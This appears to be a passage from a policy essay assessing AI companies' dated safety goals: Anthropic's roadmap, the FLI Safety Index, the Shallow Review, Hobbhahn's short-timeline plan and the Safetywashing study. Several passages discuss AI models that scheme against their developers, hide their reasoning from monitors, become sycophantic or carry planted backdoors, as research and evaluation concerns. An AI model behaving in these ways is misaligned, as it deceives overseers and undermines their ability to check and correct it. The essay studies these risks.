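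The replacement goal will be the best evidence of why Anthropic retired the old one. If Anthropic learned that auditing procedures are a poor measure of alignment, the new goal should measure alignment more directly. Another list of procedures, or a long delay in setting a new goal, would suggest that the company has trouble committing to alignment results it could fail to achieve.

### What should be ready by early 2027

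The roadmap says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" Anthropic's systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. The items it lists include "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" and other measures for upholding the Constitution.

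The page still included that expectation after Anthropic retired the goal describing how it would carry out those audits. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy likewise planned for alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability and test the auditing methods. Anthropic still says it will audit its models before AI can automate research, but no current goal specifies what the audits must include or how good they must be.

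The event that triggers this expectation is hard to recognise, and the expectation requires only that "most" of the goals be met. If Anthropic's systems reached this level in February 2027, the main security goal would not be due for another five months, and Anthropic could still meet the expectation without it. Anthropic could also meet it while unprepared on alignment, as long as enough of the other work was finished.

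The roadmap doesn't say that Anthropic would wait if it was not ready, but Anthropic may choose to anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. None of the twelve goals required this. Anthropic gives up much more by pausing than by missing a target date, and the pause counts against the view that it will do only what it has bound itself to do. The roadmap would be a natural place to state what has to be true of the models and their safeguards before general releases resume.

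### Do self-graded goals drift?

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund make one of the better cases for the roadmap, partly because they were initially fairly critical of the policy that created it. The old policy referred to strict future standards that Anthropic had never clearly defined. The roadmap replaced them with nearer-term goals, which make it easier to judge whether the company's plans are realistic and whether it is making progress. Williams and Freund also accept Anthropic's argument that the threat of a pause gave it a reason to deny that its models had reached a dangerous level. Anthropic may report bad news more honestly if it has less to lose by doing so.

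Their main worry is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could at least commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the roadmap. That would help with goals that are missed for lack of effort, but OpenAI's unkept pledge of computing power shows that such a commitment must also be defined precisely.

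Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and arguing that a document Anthropic can change whenever it likes depends on trust. He also wrote that "even the ambitious goals don't seem ambitious". He thought better security and red-teaming were worth having, but that neither would prepare anyone for the main danger, AI that rapidly improves itself and outsmarts its developers.

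Yudkowsky was blunter in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He asked people to stop being surprised each time his cynicism about the company proved right, and not to count an unfulfilled promise as evidence against him. One reader wanted to give him credit but asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand. The request was fair, because it held him to the same standard that critics want Anthropic to meet. Their forecasts are useful as evidence only if people can look them up.

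Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft of the policy and offered a less cynical explanation. He told *TIME*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with capabilities. Retiring the alignment goal fits his account, since a company in triage would keep the goals it knows how to pursue and set aside one it doesn't, even if that goal matters most.

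Anthropic has answered some of this criticism. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, thinks it preserves the forcing function of the older policy, though Mowshowitz disagrees. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of the old commitments in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Amodei's reply that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that the costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety in the past year, such as filtering biological content aggressively and delaying its Mythos model, far outweighed Calvin's list.

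A developer that needs flexibility can state its goals precisely and reserve the right to change them. The red-teaming target was exact, and Anthropic could still have dropped it with a public explanation if something more urgent had come up.

Amodei also has a broader defence, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay he describes telling new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then almost always become more interested in the practice. A roadmap could plausibly influence other companies in this way. If it does, other leading developers will start to publish dated safety goals and report on them. OpenAI set no dated goals for alignment in its September posts, so this has not yet happened at the company where it would matter most.

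It is hard to judge from twelve goals over ten months whether Anthropic has drifted towards easier ones. On October 19 it removed the alignment goal and the completed red-teaming goal, and added two that it can meet by publishing documents, which looks like drift. But on the same day it made its largest security goal harder by extending it to cover data centres and the platforms its models run on. The prototype research environment also went beyond the inventory and cost estimates that Anthropic had promised.

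The roadmap's purpose as a forcing function may explain its choice of goals better than any wish to look good. A forcing function works best on tasks that people know how to do but might neglect, so Anthropic looks for goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable". This tends to exclude tests of alignment methods, which a company can fail however hard everyone works. Of the seven goals that Anthropic has closed, five were for outputs, and it completed all five at least broadly. This is decent evidence that the company can organise itself to finish safety projects, but very little evidence about whether its models are aligned.

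The gap is wider given how Anthropic defines success. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a new annual self-assessment, measures the company against five "pillars", the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But readers have no dated alignment goal they can use to follow progress towards the first pillar.

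An outside grader would help even if the goals stayed the same. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that its February models posed very little risk from automated research. Nobody has published a comparable review of the roadmap grades. The Trust already receives the unredacted text, and the embedded evaluators are supposed to have access much like an employee's. Either could publish its own grades when the next two safety goals, on attack investigations and internal monitoring, fall due on January 1.

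## Outside reviews of the plans and their measures, 2023 to 2026

Nobody outside Anthropic has graded its roadmap goal by goal. Since 2023, several groups have compared safety plans across the field and mostly concluded that the plans had too little substance. Few looked specifically for milestones, so what they measured matters as well as what they concluded.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators, such as bug bounties and whistleblowing policies. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. For the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, the institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, including survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Not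 every expert graded every area.

The area closest to alignment is existential safety, which covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
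| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F | F |

The reviewers said that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". These companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, which are two of the four indicators in this area. A D+ is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a company's plan.

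The previous edition also found that none of eight companies had a robust strategy for controlling AI smarter than people, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The institute's *Wrapping up 2025* called existential safety the industry's "core structural weakness". Small changes in the overall grades between the two editions may mean little, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators. The basic finding about strategy did not change, although Anthropic had published its Frontier Safety Roadmap between the two editions.

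### Risk bounds and milestones

The institute also looked for a "quantitative safety plan", meaning numerical limits on the risk that control or alignment fails, and found none from any of the nine companies.

In Cumming's announcement, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

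Nobody could establish Russell's figure by observation alone, because 95% confidence in it would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure. A company would have to derive the figure from an understanding of how the system works. ARC hopes to make such calculations possible, but so far its methods work mainly on random networks.

The missing risk bounds show that companies cannot say how safe their systems are, but not that their plans are uncheckable. A company could estimate a 1% annual risk and still have no milestone for judging, before deployment, whether its research was reducing that risk. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was a good milestone, with a date and a clear comparison, and the company met it, but the result does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

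Risk bounds could become milestones if companies had to meet progressively stricter ones. For example, an outside panel might have to accept an argument that the annual risk is below one in a hundred before a company could let AI agents run experiments unsupervised, and below one in a thousand before it could let them help train their successors. The panel would still have to agree on what evidence supports such numbers.

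The institute's criteria come closest to milestones when it asks companies to specify when they would halt development and how they would respond to serious warning signs of misalignment. Both address the last of the five questions, what changes after a failure. None of the 37 indicators counts how many dated safety goals a company has set, or how many it has met, missed or rewritten. Only two of the roadmap's deadlines had passed by June 3, so there was little to count. The next edition could cover a much longer record, including the alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October.

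One reviewer objected to interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention" and because it addresses only "most" problems. This criticism is fair against a whole safety plan but weaker against a milestone, because a company that cannot detect misalignment cannot show that it has prevented any.

### How much weight the grades can bear

The institute relies mainly on public documents and admits it cannot verify what companies tell it. It also says it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy. Z.ai, for instance, told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published one. Z.ai received the same F as DeepSeek, which did not answer the survey. Outsiders can't check an unpublished plan, so the F is a reasonable grade for accountability, but Z.ai may be better prepared than it looks.

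The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigner, and says in its summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, so it is partly grading companies on whether they support its campaign.

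The endorsement probably has little direct effect on the overall grade. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would account for a sixtieth of that grade, and it isn't part of the existential safety grade. But reviewers choose their own weights, and a panel less worried about superintelligence might have graded more generously. The finding about risk bounds depends much less on opinion, because a single published bound would refute it.

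### A catalogue without a column for failure

Reviews that grade companies leave out most individual research agendas. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, an annual catalogue by Arb Research, covers them. The 2025 edition, the third, contains around 800 links. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects.

A typical entry gives:

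- a short summary and a theory of change
- the general approach, such as engineering
- the target case, roughly how difficult a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant for
- the standard alignment problems it might help with
- some of the people involved, the funders and published critiques

The catalogue shows what a research group hopes to achieve, but it has no standard field for the next result the group expects or for a result that would count against the agenda. The compilers track work that "didn't pan out", but readers learn this only after the work has failed.

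The sample consists of only the first 21 individual agendas with a stated theory of change. They range from unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, to activation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity. The sample leans towards methods for controlling the behaviour of current models, so it may not represent the more theoretical agendas.

| What the entry contains | Number of entries out of 21 |
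|---|---|
| Target case: average | 10 |
| Target case: pessimistic | 7 |
| Target case: worst-case | 1 |
| Target case: varies, or not given | 3 |
| An explicit condition the theory of change depends on | 2 |
| A date, pass mark or named judge | 0 |

The two conditions are useful. The entry on monitoring a model's chain of thought says the method depends on the reasoning staying faithful and not becoming obfuscated under training. This is the weakness Pachocki later reported at OpenAI, although the entry does not say how much obfuscation would be too much. The entry on shaping models' personalities assumes that a structured "persona space" exists, which researchers could look for.

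These summaries are short, so the compilers may have left out some research groups' milestones. For OpenAI, though, the catalogue lists "None" under "public alignment agenda", with a note that the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak offers personal views.

Adding one question to each entry would help: "What result in the next year would make you less confident in this agenda?" Most research leads could answer in a few minutes. By the third edition, readers could compare two years of predictions with what happened. Some predictions would be vague, and researchers would have an incentive to predict results they were already sure of, but even those predictions would be informative.

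### Asking the companies for a plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, thought it plausible that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He argued that continuing without a clear plan was becoming irresponsible. He wanted companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out only secret information, so that governments, academics and others could criticise them. He considered existing safety frameworks a good step but not detailed enough.

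To start the discussion, he imagined a company that expects to build such AI by 2027, will follow any plan he proposes, but will accept no more than a three-month delay. He thought the plan had to achieve at least two things:

1. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company protects its model weights to at least the second-highest level in a RAND report on the subject.
2. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming.

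Each goal has an event as its deadline, and the security goal also has a published standard. The scheming goal matters more for alignment but has no test, so a company with weak detection methods could wrongly believe it had met the goal.

Hobbhahn sorted the work into two layers. The first, which he considered essential, includes keeping models' reasoning readable, monitoring it, developing controls that would work even on a scheming model, and understanding scheming much better. The second includes improved training methods, interpretability and a stronger safety culture. He expected interpretability and scalable oversight to improve, but assumed that neither could support a safety case on its own by 2027.

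A few of his suggestions include numbers. He wanted companies to keep reasoning readable even if that meant up to twice the cost in ordinary uses and five times the cost in high-stakes ones. He also suggested searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming. These would make good resource pledges and output goals, but he did not say how faithful the reasoning has to be or how much scheming would be too much.

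Hobbhahn's forecast of AI capabilities was much easier to check than his safety plan. He predicted that in 2026 AI would reliably complete machine learning engineering tasks that take people eight hours. OpenAI's September figures suggest he was close, though perhaps a little early on reliability, since its agents still often needed human help. His safety plan had no comparable yearly predictions, so nobody can tell whether it is ahead of or behind schedule.

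He acknowledged such gaps, calling the post "low-effort" and asking for better plans. He wanted a future version to state how much risk the company would accept and to include tests of whether different safeguards fail on the same cases. He also thought a company's leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for it. That last suggestion is the most useful part of the post for anyone designing milestones, because it covers what would change if a milestone were missed.

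One reader pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't act in time, and asked for a version that relies mainly on them. Another thought the plan relied too much on monitoring and said too little about how to align the model. A third warned that the proposed level of security would not stop the most capable states from stealing the weights if they made it a priority.

Hobbhahn claimed that leaving out any essential measure would very likely be catastrophic. A commenter argued that readable reasoning plus good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first such system from scheming successfully, even without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn agreed that he had overstated the point and said he meant that omitting a measure would exceed the risk he was willing to take. Under his revised claim, missing a milestone could call for more caution without showing that the whole plan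 had failed.

Hobbhahn had also suggested a prize for the best plan. Manifund's *contest for better short timeline agi safety plans*, a 2025 funding proposal, described a similar prize, with budget options that put the total prize money between about $15,000 and $100,000. According to the proposal, comprehensive plans "remain underspecified", and the most thorough technical example is the 2025 safety paper by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, which sets no dates. Under the proposed criteria, judges would favour plans with sample timelines, estimated costs and ways to handle failures. The criteria would have been stronger if they had also required pass marks.

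Companies published more detail after January 2025, including DeepMind's paper and Anthropic's roadmap, whether or not Hobbhahn influenced them. Eighteen months later, the index's reviewers still found no explicit strategy.

### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A plan can have a number, a date and an independent judge and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely popular safety benchmarks track a model's capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

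They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is that set of weights, then

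capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers calculated each safety benchmark's Spearman correlation with this score. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 100% if the models rank in the same order for safety and capability, and −100% if the order is reversed. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything under 40% as low.

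| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
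| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Measuring capability by training compute instead of benchmark scores gave similar results, such as an 83.1% correlation with TruthfulQA. On some other safety benchmarks, more capable models scored worse because they were more sycophantic or knew more about weapons.

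Suppose a company's model scores 70% on a truthfulness benchmark, and the company promises that its next model will reach 80%. If the next model would score 82% simply because it is larger, the company will keep its promise even if its honesty research achieves nothing, so the milestone's diagnostic value would be close to 1. A promise to reduce sycophancy would have been harder to keep by accident, because sycophancy was increasing.

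Sometimes the problem is in the formula. People often measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with the Brier score, where lower is better. In a simple case, the score is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. The second, called refinement, shrinks as an accurate model becomes more accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
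|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Stronger | 95% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

In this invented example, the weaker model is perfectly calibrated and the stronger one is clearly underconfident, yet the stronger one has a much better Brier score. Among real language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and a measure based on the calibration term alone. A company could therefore fix some milestones by choosing a better formula.

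These results come from at most 26 models, so a measured correlation of 60% could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models ranged from very small to fairly large, and capability might predict safety scores less well among leading models of similar ability. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers advised rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

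A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If a safety property reliably improves as models grow, researchers can work on something else. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation.

The criticism of scalable oversight is the least convincing part of the study. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions that its creators intended for experiments on helping people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Such an experiment measures how much an oversight method improves the judge's answers. Ren and colleagues instead measured how many questions each model could answer unaided, which depends on capability. Their finding is a good reason not to present a high GPQA score as progress on oversight, but oversight experiments that use GPQA could still be informative.

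Ren and colleagues partly anticipated the reply that researchers can hold the model fixed and compare results with and without a safety method. They argued that people tend to drop such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. In early research on image recognition, for example, some measures of robustness controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They therefore recommended building a control for capability into the benchmark and reporting the benchmark's correlation with capability.

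A milestone can define its pass mark relative to a control. For example, it could require a ten-point gain over an identical model trained without the method being tested, instead of a score of 80%. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and Anthropic's "safety gap" measure already include related comparisons.

Even when the model is held fixed, a training method might raise a benchmark score by making the model better at recognising tests. The study also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden triggers planted in a model. Its evidence therefore does not cover tests with planted flaws, like *AuditBench*, and the designers of such tests would have to check separately whether a more capable auditor passes them without a better auditing method.
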